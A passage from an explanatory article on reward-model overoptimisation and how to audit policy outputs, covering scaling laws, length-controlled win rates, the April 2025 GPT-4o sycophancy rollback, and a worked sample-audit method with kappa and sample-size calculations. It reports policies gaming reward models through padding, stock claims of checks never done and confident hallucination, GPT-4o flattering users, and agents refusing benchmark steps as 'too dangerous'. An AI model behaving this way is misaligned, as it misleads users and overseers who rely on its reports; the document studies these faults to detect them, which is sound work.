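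Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to more than one kind of error. If a reward model's score is true quality plus random noise, selecting high scores partly selects for noise. Under their assumptions, this makes the gain in quality smaller than the score suggests but never turns it into a loss. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to extrapolation, as when a reward model that has learned to favour length scores answers far longer than any in its training data. They mention that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

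Scores on a single prompt are much more erratic than the average across prompts. One example in the paper's appendix is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one the reward model scored highest was "A sponge", at 0.23. The highest-scoring of 100 was about a tornado and scored 0.90, although the gold model rated it well below "A sponge". The highest-scoring of 30,000 described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity", and the gold model rated it slightly above "A sponge".

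The gold model, which stands in for the true reward, also rewarded some odd things, and this limits what the curves can tell us about padding and false confidence. If raters prefer a confident tone, a gold model trained on their choices will reward it, and the measured "true" reward will rise along with the exploit. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out this mismatch between labels and what people want, so real overoptimisation could begin earlier than the curves suggest.

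### What the text looked like

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had run the same kind of test with human raters. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked raters to compare the results with summaries written by the posts' own authors. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the raters' preferences fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

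They published eight summaries from a policy at a KL distance of about 250. One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to take up gymnastics. The policy's version began:

> 28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???

One summary mentioned "negatively effecting" his fitness and ended with a plea for help. All eight summaries contain "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row, a misspelled "thought", the word "dumbass" and the word "pls". Six say that somebody had already tried a compromise, which the human-written summaries don't mention. Stiennon and colleagues describe the texts as long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, but accurate about the rough gist.

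These summaries are full of boilerplate, and perhaps invented details as well, and a reader would need only about three of them to see the problem. But the team had optimized this policy far beyond any setting it would have used, and summaries from a policy slightly past its peak would look much more ordinary. The samples show that dreadful text can get a high score, but we can't tell from them how early a reader would have noticed the problem.

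### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the evidence for these curves beyond GPT-3 by fitting the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO. The formula, fitted to GPT-4 win rates in place of true reward, had half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance, although a quadratic in d, the square root of that distance, did about as well. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, so padding cannot have been the whole problem.

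Gao and colleagues had also varied the amount of preference data, without finding a clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL distance of K, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

Further optimisation helps until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, the data can't support more optimisation, and the policy risks overoptimising. The experiments on M, the number of comparisons, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, newer reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true reward closely followed the square root of log M. Plain log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better in some runs with noisy labels, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact shape of the curve.

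If the rule holds, a hundred times as many comparisons allow only about 4.6 more units of KL. A team that borrows a KL limit from another project may therefore already be past its own peak. However, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and their judge was again a reward model. They list human preferences and policy training as next steps.

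### KL distance and mean length

KL distance doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare training methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain. They also note that some changes raise KL without affecting the proxy or the true reward, while a small, well-aimed change could greatly alter behaviour. In their runs, a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not increase the true reward at a given KL distance, though they caution that this result could depend on the training settings.

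The numbers for a surface exploit can be tiny. In the earlier example, where a useless closing sentence spread from 5% to 75% of answers, the shift accounts for a KL distance of about 1.7. If a word triples from one answer in a thousand to three, the minimum is

0.003 × ln 3 + 0.997 × ln(0.997 / 0.999) ≈ 0.0013

A habit like OpenAI's creature words could grow for months without visibly moving the KL curve on a chart that runs to 20 or 100.

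Mean length is a better sign of padding. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on dialogues in which preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. On these data and on a set of Reddit summaries, standard DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the dataset. A plot of mean length would have shown this at once. KL would have been a poor substitute, since they found only a weak correlation between KL and length. Among the policies they trained with a length penalty, some moved further from the reference policy and won more comparisons than others whose answers had the same average length.

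A rise in mean length doesn't always indicate padding, because longer answers can be better. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, their largest model's win rate over human-written summaries fell by about five points, to roughly 65%, so length explained some, but not most, of its advantage. Mean length also stays flat when filler replaces an equal amount of content, or when padding on simple questions offsets missing steps on hard ones. It is nearly useless for detecting confident hallucination, because a wrong year is as long as the correct one.

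### Win rates, and how to correct them for length

A win rate can mislead because the judge may share the reward model's biases, even though comparing whole answers makes the win rate look closer to true reward. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the baseline model with itself, changing only how detailed it was told to be. The model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The older Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when asked for detail, which would have put it well ahead of a GPT-4 version that scored 15.8% without such a request.

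To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's decisions:

chance of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The first term represents the model's quality, the second the difference in length, and the third how hard the instruction is for the baseline. The length term flattens out for large differences, since the tenth extra paragraph matters less than the first. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.2 for a typical comparison, and the length term adds 0.6. The raw win rate is logistic(0.4), or 60%, but the corrected rate is logistic(−0.2), or 45%, so the model loses to the baseline once length is accounted for.

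After correction, the baseline's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. The benchmark's rank correlation with user votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena voters also tend to pick longer answers, so the higher correlation doesn't prove that the length bias is gone.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model to estimate the effect of length. A policy that pads everything supplies no short ones, which weakens the estimate. Dubois and colleagues also deliberately restrain the length term so that nobody can gain by cutting off bad answers, which probably credits some of the advantage of uniform padding to the model itself.

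The Arena has its own correction. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the organisation that ran the site added four features to the Bradley-Terry model behind its rankings: differences in length, headings, bold type and lists. For length, it used

(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

so that 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer than in a long one. It then rescaled each feature to make the coefficients comparable. Length got 0.249, and none of the other three exceeded 0.031. Between otherwise equal models, one unit of extra length would win 56% of votes, about the size of the mild preferences in the earlier worked examples. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long.

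With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These models are old, but changes this large could reverse a decision about which checkpoint to keep. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. If careful answers are longer because they explain more, the correction also removes credit for the explanation. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone to the controls.

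These corrections adjust only for features that someone has named, so none of them adjusts for an invented date. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers, and reported a "concerning bias" in the ratings of answers with factual errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* compares LLM judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and finds no correlation.

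### Accuracy benchmarks

Benchmarks with an answer key are hard to game, but most of them grade only the final answer. Scores barely changed while Zhang and colleagues' policy started using bold type, and accuracy can even rise as hallucination gets worse if wrong guesses aren't penalized.

Older automatic metrics for open-ended text compare its wording with a reference text. Stiennon and colleagues tested one of these, ROUGE, which counts overlapping words and phrases. It agreed with human raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised model, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback. Checking a metric against people before training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work on the policy's later output.

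### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of metrics missing a fault involved sycophancy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

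The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Another change was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

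OpenAI reviewed the update in the usual way. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for launch tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems.

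OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, a step it informally called "vibe checks". Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the good metrics and launched the model because users in the test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

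By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch based on proxy measurements or qualitative judgement, even when A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to interactive testing, and in some cases run an opt-in trial with users before launch.

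The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward came from the same buttons. The test and the reward could miss the same problems, so the model's good test results added little evidence that the update was good.

The testers' unease is real evidence for hands-on reading, because it came before launch and was a better guide than the metrics. But the testers didn't identify what was wrong. A team can't work out from "slightly off" which prompts to examine, how common the fault is or which reward to change. A reader who checked a hundred answers to personal questions against a written list of faults might have identified the problem, but nobody did this, so the case can't show whether it would have worked. OpenAI also doesn't say how many testers objected, or how often testers had misgivings about updates that turned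 out fine. If they had misgivings before every launch, their warning would be much weaker evidence.

### How much evidence there is for reading

There is very little evidence that reading samples catches exploits before metrics do. The GPT-4o update is one documented case of a warning before launch, but the account came afterwards from OpenAI itself. In the creature-word case, complaints and a hunch came before the word counts, but nobody had planned to read samples. In Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentator read through Arena votes by hand and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests. This helped explain a surprising ranking, but only after the ranking was public.

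Stiennon and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that fresh human judgements can detect overoptimisation that the reward model's score misses. Once the summaries were heavily optimised, further optimisation raised their reward model scores but made human raters prefer them less. The raters compared pairs of summaries rather than looking for named faults, and the team did not test whether they detected the problem sooner than a length chart or word counter would.

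Programs detect some problems better than human readers do. A program can spot a doubling in length within minutes, and it can find a word that appears in three answers out of a thousand with far less effort than a person can. Readers have a better chance with faults that nobody has written a program to count, such as an empty caveat or a reassurance given to someone who didn't need it.

A fair test would use two policies, one trained on a reward with a planted bias and the other on a clean reward, with checkpoints saved from both. One team would see only the metrics and another only a sample of answers from each checkpoint, and neither would know which policy was trained on the biased reward. The results should include false alarms on the clean policy as well as how early each team noticed the fault, because a team that flags every checkpoint would appear to detect it earliest.

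## How to run a sample audit, step by step

A sample audit is a planned reading of a policy's own outputs to find and count faults. Researchers have recommended similar checks for years but have seldom done them. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) looked for error analyses in papers that presented a text-writing system at three conferences on computer-generated text. They found them in none of the 16 papers from 2010, one of the 20 from 2015, and four of the 35 from 2020.

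Better guides exist now, but a standardised approach is "still missing", according to Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, collects current practice from the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and others. It covers AI systems in general, so a team auditing a policy during training has to combine such guides with ordinary research method.

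| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the prompts and decoding settings | General method |
| 2. Draw answers from the current checkpoint and the reference policy | Published advice on testing reward models |
| 3. Hide scores and model names, and shuffle the answers | Published practice |
| 4. Read some answers in pairs and others singly | General method |
| 5. Write free notes, then turn recurring notes into codes | Published practice |
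| 6. Have two readers code a fresh sample | Published practice |
| 7. Check factual claims against outside sources | Published practice |
| 8. Compare the codes with the reward scores | Published, but with few worked cases |
| 9. Continue, investigate or stop | General method |

### Preparing the answers

Before anyone reads the samples, the team should write down which faults it expects and what result would make it stop training. Van Miltenburg and colleagues warn that expectations can make readers overlook other errors, and they suggest registering the plan in advance. The stopping rule comes from general research method rather than their paper. It is useful because a team can easily find reasons to dismiss a bad result after weeks of expensive training.

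The prompts should resemble what users send, and the policy should not have trained on them. Every model in the audit should use the same decoding settings, such as temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each token) and maximum length, and these should match what users will get. A low length limit cuts off closing lines, where much padding and boilerplate appears. Removing the unfinished answers from the sample, a common cleaning step, would exclude the longest ones.

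Each prompt goes to both the current checkpoint and the reference policy. Without the reference policy's answers, a reader who finds "I hope this helps" in 30% of the checkpoint's answers can't tell whether reinforcement learning contributed to it. Lamparth and colleagues advise measuring how much each surface feature changes from a fixed reference policy and reporting this next to the change in true reward. They don't think accuracy on a fixed test set is enough. In one comparison they cite, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, led to the worst average results after training, while one that scored 73.6 led to the best.

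Someone who will not be reading the answers then gives each one a random number, shuffles them and keeps the key. The readers see the prompt and the answer, but not the reward score or the model's name.

The best evidence for hiding this information comes from medicine. *The impact of blinding on trial results* pooled three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials, and concluded that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate the benefits of treatment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that, for subjective yes/no outcomes, odds ratios were about 36% lower in unblinded trials, which made the treatments look better. That figure comes from one underlying study and has a 95% interval of 4% to 57%. An analysis that mixed objective and subjective outcomes found almost no difference. By analogy, blinding should matter more when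 auditors judge padding than when they count a phrase.

Blinding can also fail. Once readers have noticed that some answers end with an odd stock phrase, they can guess which model wrote them. When the readers finish, the team can ask them to guess the source of each answer. The team can then report how often they were right.

A sensible order is to read answers in pairs to find faults, then one at a time to count them, with different prompts for each step. Each pair shows the checkpoint's answer beside the reference policy's answer to the same prompt, in random left-right order, so differences stand out. But the reader can easily miss a fault that both models share, and pairs don't show how common a fault is. Reading answers one at a time does, because the reader marks whether each one has the fault.

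### From free notes to codes

A case in the guide by Dubois and colleagues shows why people should read samples before counting patterns in them. The team was testing AI agents on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, and the scores were unexpectedly low. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. They then searched all the transcripts for words such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed many others, because the models worded their refusals differently. A team that began with the word search would have concluded that refusals were rare.

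Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, describe the usual way to get from reading outputs to counting faults. A person who knows the subject reads outputs and writes open-ended notes on whatever is wrong, which qualitative researchers call open coding. That person then groups similar notes into categories, a step called axial coding, and counts how often each category occurs. In the current version of their guide, a person annotates at least 30 outputs before looking at any suggestions from an AI agent. The agent can then search for likely examples of the same faults, and the person keeps reading until new outputs reveal no new kinds of fault. They suggest a varied pool of roughly 100 outputs.

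Husain and Shankar tell beginners to note only the first failure in each output, because an early error can cause later ones. That suits a long series of agent actions, but padding at the end of a short answer rarely follows from an error at the start, so an auditor should note every fault. The audit also needs a separate sample for counting faults, because those an agent finds by searching a pool of outputs don't show how common faults are.

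*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how developers review AI-written code, applied the whole sequence to open-ended survey answers. Two researchers independently read 100 randomly chosen responses, compared their categories and merged them into a codebook with a description and decision rules for each code. They then coded the remaining responses independently and measured their agreement. They settled most disagreements by discussion, and a third, more experienced person decided the rest.

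### A coding sheet for padding, boilerplate and confident hallucination

For each test, the reader gives one yes or no for the whole response. Otherwise, two readers who agree that a paragraph is bad might record different counts, one marking a single fault and the other four.

| Code | Test | Borderline example |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Could I delete a passage or some formatting without any plausible user losing a fact, reason, step, condition, means of checking or ease of reading? | An answer on changing a tap washer says twice to turn off the water. If the second reminder comes at the step where it matters: no. If it directly follows the first: yes. |
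| Boilerplate | Does the answer contain a stock sentence from the team's list that nothing in the prompt calls for? | "I'm sorry for your loss", in an answer about probate. If the user has mentioned her father's death: no. If the question is general: yes. |
| Confident hallucination | Does an outside source show that a claim is false or invented, and does the answer state that claim without doubt? | The answer opens with "Some details may be wrong" and later gives an invented date as fact. Yes, because the warning doesn't tell the user which detail to doubt. |

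The list of stock sentences comes from the free notes. Readers should copy out the passage that supports each yes, so that a third person can settle disputes without rereading the whole answer. The sheet also needs a space for other faults, including at least missing steps, because some newer reward models score long answers lower, which can encourage leaving steps out.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues would object to the word "hallucination" because, in their view, it describes what happened inside the system, which readers can't reliably infer from the text. The test above therefore relies only on what the answer states and what outside sources show. Coding a date as false this way doesn't establish whether the policy lacked the fact or misused it.

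### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose that two readers, Ines and Tom, separately code the same 100 answers for padding.

| | Tom: yes | Tom: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines: yes | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Ines: no | 3 | 70 | 73 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 82 answers, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If Ines said yes at random 27% of the time and Tom 15% of the time, they would still agree on

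0.27 × 0.15 + 0.73 × 0.85 = 0.661

or about 66% of answers. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the readers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Ines and Tom, kappa is (0.82 − 0.661) / (1 − 0.661), or 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

One common scale calls 0.47 "moderate". McHugh, in a guide for medical researchers, thinks such labels too generous and regards anything below 0.60 as inadequate. Van Miltenburg and colleagues give 0.8 as an example of a threshold, for a related measure called Krippendorff's alpha. All these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. The estimate is also rough. Its standard error is

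√(observed × (1 − observed) / n) / (1 − chance)

which is 0.11 here, so the 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 0.69.

The table is more useful than the kappa for finding out what went wrong. Ines marked 15 answers that Tom passed, while Tom marked only three that Ines passed. Careless readers would disagree about equally often in both directions, so Ines probably has a stricter idea of padding. A clearer rule could resolve the disagreement.

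Kappa is hard to interpret when a fault is rare, as exploits often are early in training. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, yet kappa was only 0.18, because nearly all the dogs were judged fit and the agreement expected by chance was 86%. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that the vets agreed on 27 fit dogs and 26 unfit ones, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

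It helps to report agreement on each verdict separately. If a is the number of answers that both readers marked yes, and b and c are the two kinds of disagreement, agreement on yes is

2a / (2a + b + c)

For Ines and Tom it is 57% for yes and 89% for no. In the dog data, agreement was 94% on fit dogs and 22% on unfit ones. An audit should report these figures along with kappa and the raw percentage. An adjusted kappa, calculated as twice the observed agreement minus 1, would give Ines and Tom a higher score of 0.64, but Kowalska and colleagues say that it should not replace the ordinary kappa.

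### Checking claims and comparing scores

Readers can judge padding from the answer alone, but checking for hallucination requires outside sources. The checker lists each name, date, figure, quotation and citation that matters to the answer, then looks it up in a source that the policy did not write. The checker marks each item as supported, contradicted or not found. "Not found" is a separate verdict because a failed search doesn't prove invention, as Naboulsi's citation checks showed. When a claim is false, the checker also records whether the answer expressed doubt about it.

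The team can now open the key and see which answers the reward model preferred. The simplest check, as described in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), is to correlate a feature with the reward model's score across all answers. As with length, this correlation can mislead when it pools answers to different prompts. Suppose the team draws eight answers to each of two prompts, and some contain a stock phrase.

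| Prompt | With the phrase | Average score | Without it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 1 answer | 3.4 | 7 answers | 3.0 |
| Tax question | 6 answers | 1.9 | 2 answers | 1.4 |
| Both together | 7 answers | 2.1 | 9 answers | 2.6 |

Answers with the phrase score higher within each prompt but lower when all prompts are pooled, because the phrase is most common on the tax question, where all scores are low. The team should therefore compare answers to the same prompt, as OpenAI did when it compared answers to the same problem with and without creature words. For every prompt that has both kinds of answer, the team takes the difference in score, then averages the differences.

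Even a consistent difference doesn't show that the phrase raised the reward, since answers with the phrase may be better in other ways. The team can test this by deleting the phrase from an answer, leaving everything else unchanged, and scoring both versions.

### An invented audit of two checkpoints

Ines and Tom's team is training a general assistant and has saved checkpoints at steps 500 and 1,500. The reward model's average score was 0.4 for the reference policy, 1.1 at step 500, and 1.9 at step 1,500. Average length has hardly changed, and an LLM judge prefers the later checkpoint. The team wrote down in advance that it will stop the run if a fault is at least twice as common as in the reference policy, the rise is too large to be chance, and the reward model gives higher scores to responses with the fault. If only some of these conditions hold, it will investigate.

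Ines and Tom each read 40 unlabelled pairs of answers, one from the reference policy and one from step 1,500. Some of their notes become codes.

| Raw note | What it becomes |
|---|---|
| "Wanted a limerick. Ends 'I've double-checked this for accuracy.' Checked what?" | Boilerplate |
| "Same line after a soup recipe" | Boilerplate |
| "Good on tides, then a sentence about how fascinating the sea is" | Padding |
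| "Page number for a Darwin quotation, very sure of itself. Real?" | A claim to check |
| "No oven temperature" | Other: missing step |

The line about double-checking could also count as an invented action, since the policy may not have checked anything. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest several ways to handle this ambiguity, including marking both codes or setting a fixed order of preference. Ines and Tom decide to code the line only as boilerplate, because the answer doesn't show whether the policy checked anything, and they add this ruling to the sheet.

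They test the sheet on 100 answers to new prompts and get the table with a kappa of 0.47. Eleven of the 18 disagreements about padding concern closing summaries in short answers. They add a rule that a summary in an answer of under 150 words is padding unless it adds a decision or a ranking.

They then code a new sample of 300 answers, one from each of the three models to each of 100 new prompts. Kappa for padding is now 0.77, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.86. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because it treats the answers as independent, although the three answers to each prompt resemble each other. The counts below are from after they settle their disagreements and a colleague checks the claims.

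| Answers out of 100 with | Reference policy | Step 500 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| Boilerplate | 6 | 15 | 41 |
| A false claim, with or without doubt | 17 | 16 | 18 |
| Confident hallucination | 12 | 13 | 18 |

The rise in padding could easily be chance in a sample of this size, but the rise in boilerplate is unlikely to be. The policy makes false claims about as often as before, but five of the reference policy's 17 answers with false claims expressed doubt about them, while none of the 18 from step 1,500 did.

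To compare rewards, the team draws eight more answers to each of 40 prompts from step 1,500. On 31 prompts, only some of the answers contain the line about double-checking. Those with the line score higher on 27 of the 31, by 0.5 on average. Deleting the line lowers an answer's score by 0.4 on average, so most of the difference comes from the line itself.

The team also inserts "I'm not certain, but" before each of the 18 confident false claims from step 1,500, and the score falls in 16 cases. When they do the same to 18 true claims, the score falls in 17 cases, so the reward model seems to penalise expressions of doubt whether or not the claim is true.

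Finally, a colleague who has not coded anything reads 100 unlabelled pairs of answers, one answer from each checkpoint, and chooses the better answer in each pair. The colleague prefers the later checkpoint's answer in 48 pairs, which shows no visible improvement, although the reward model's score rose by 0.8 between the two checkpoints.

Boilerplate meets all the conditions, so the team stops the run. It doesn't release the checkpoint from step 500 instead, because that checkpoint already produces more than twice as much boilerplate as the reference policy. The reward model clearly gives higher scores to responses that leave out doubt, but the counts are small, so the team puts the loss of doubt on the list to investigate. It keeps padding on the sheet for the next audit and takes no action on it for now.

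### What it costs, when to read, and who should do it

The time an audit takes depends on how long the answers are and how many claims they contain. Assuming plausible times for each task, the hypothetical audit would take about 72 reader hours.

| Task | Amount | Minutes each | Readers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free notes | 40 pairs | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Trial coding | 100 answers | 3 | 2 | 10 |
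| Main coding | 300 answers | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Checking claims | 150 claims | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| Choosing the better answer | 100 pairs | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Settling disagreements | 2 hours of discussion | – | 2 | 4 |

Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend a pilot partly to replace such guesses with measured times. Later audits of the same policy take less time because the sheet already exists. The total is about 35 hours if one reader codes all 300 answers, a second codes 100 of them as a check, and someone verifies the claims. That is too long to repeat at every checkpoint, but an hour and a half is enough to read 30 answers and write notes.

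Auditors should do the first reading before reinforcement learning starts, to get the reference policy's rates and a first draft of the sheet. After that, it makes more sense to space short readings at regular intervals of KL distance than of time, because a policy can change a lot in one week and hardly at all in the next. Auditors should do a full audit before a release and before developers reuse the policy's answers as fine-tuning data, a step that OpenAI thinks helped spread "goblin". This schedule is based on general method, and nobody seems to have tested it against another. For systems already in use, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week.

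The guides differ on who should read the samples. Husain and Shankar want a domain expert, ideally a single "benevolent dictator" who decides what counts as a failure. Van Miltenburg and colleagues want at least two annotators who are independent of the people reporting the results. A team can satisfy both by having one expert define the failures and two independent annotators apply the definitions. The people who trained the policy know its usual faults and can help with the free notes, but they shouldn't count the failures, because they have a stake in the result and may recognise the policy's answers.

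The expertise readers need depends on the prompts. Most people can judge a limerick, but in one project that Van Miltenburg and colleagues mention, nurses identified errors in computer-written reports for the parents of newborns in intensive care. In either case, readers need practice on answers with known faults, and the team should decide beforehand how many faults a reader must find to qualify. Anthropic lists fatigue and differences between reviewers among the weaknesses of manual reading, so it is sensible to shorten sessions and repeat a few answers.

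### The objection that reading is subjective

A developer might reasonably refuse to stop an expensive training run because two colleagues dislike the policy's style. OpenAI faced a milder version of this choice when testers raised "subjective flags" about GPT-4o. An unplanned reading gives no failure rate because nobody counts the answers read, and someone who reads until they find three bad answers will find them in any model. The reader also usually knows which model is new, which can bias their judgment.

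A coded audit replaces an impression, such as "the model feels off", with a count, such as "41 of 100 answers contain a stock sentence that the prompt did not call for, compared with 6 before training". Anyone who doubts the number can recount the same answers using the same sheet. Blinding makes it harder for readers to favour a model, and kappa shows whether they are applying the same rule.

Agreement can also improve a great deal. In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025), two experienced researchers sorted the errors of an AI coding tool into types. Their agreement rose from 68.2% in the first round to 96.9% after they resolved their differences, and their average kappa rose from 0.11 to 0.91. If they recoded errors they had already discussed, some of the gain reflects those discussions, which is why an audit should use a fresh sample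 after every change to the sheet.

*Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) stresses that high agreement shows consistency, not correctness, and that systematic errors can persist even when coding is stable. If Ines and Tom both find a confident tone reassuring, they will agree and miss the same invented claims, so the claims need to be checked against an outside source. Some qualitative researchers don't accept agreement as a standard at all. In reflexive thematic analysis, the researcher's own interpretation is part of the method. That approach may suit the free notes, where an unusual reader can spot something new, but a decision to stop training needs counts that a second person can reproduce.

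Metrics also depend on human judgement, and sometimes only reading samples reveals that the judgement was poor. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, first scored 42% on the agent benchmark CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% with these errors fixed and fewer restrictions on how the agent worked.

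## How many samples to read, and which

How many answers a team should read depends on how common the fault is and whether the team wants to find it or measure its growth. In Ines and Tom's audit, 100 answers from each model were enough to show that boilerplate had spread, but too few to tell whether padding had.

### The chance of seeing a fault at least once

If a share p of the policy's answers has a fault, an answer drawn at random is free of it with probability 1 − p. All of n independent draws are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of drawing at least one faulty answer is

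1 − (1 − p)^n

A random sample of 30 answers takes about an hour and a half to read. It has a 79% chance of including a fault that occurs in 5% of answers, but only a 26% chance if the fault occurs in 1%. For a 95% chance, the sample must contain at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) answers, where p is the proportion of answers with the fault.

Sampling a faulty answer doesn't help if the reader misses the fault. Let s be the reader sensitivity, the probability that a reader notices a fault that is present. The reader then finds a fault in each sampled answer with probability ps, which replaces p in the formula.

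| Prevalence | Answers to read if the reader notices every fault | Answers to read if the reader notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The last column assumes that the reader misses faults at random. A reader who doesn't think of closing summaries as padding has zero sensitivity to them and will miss them however many answers they read.

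When the aim is only to find a fault, a second reader should usually read new answers. If two readers each notice half of the faults independently, together they would notice 75% of the faults in answers they both read. To find a fault that occurs in 5% of answers, they would both need to read 79 answers, or 158 readings in total, compared with 119 if only one of them reads each answer. Measuring agreement between readers still requires both to read the same answers.

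A similar calculation applies when a reader finds no exploits. If a fraction p of answers contains an exploit, a sample of n answers will be clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. For samples of more than about 30, this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean answers, a team can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below about 1%.

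Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects as well as how many patients they studied. In an audit of n answers, thoroughness corresponds to the reader's sensitivity s, the share of faults the reader notices, and the limit becomes 3/(ns). If the reader notices half of the faults, finding none in 300 answers rules out only a prevalence above 2%.

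The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. If 40 of the 300 answers were about medicine and none contained an invented dose, up to about 7% of the policy's medical answers could still contain one.

### Reading where the fault is likely to be

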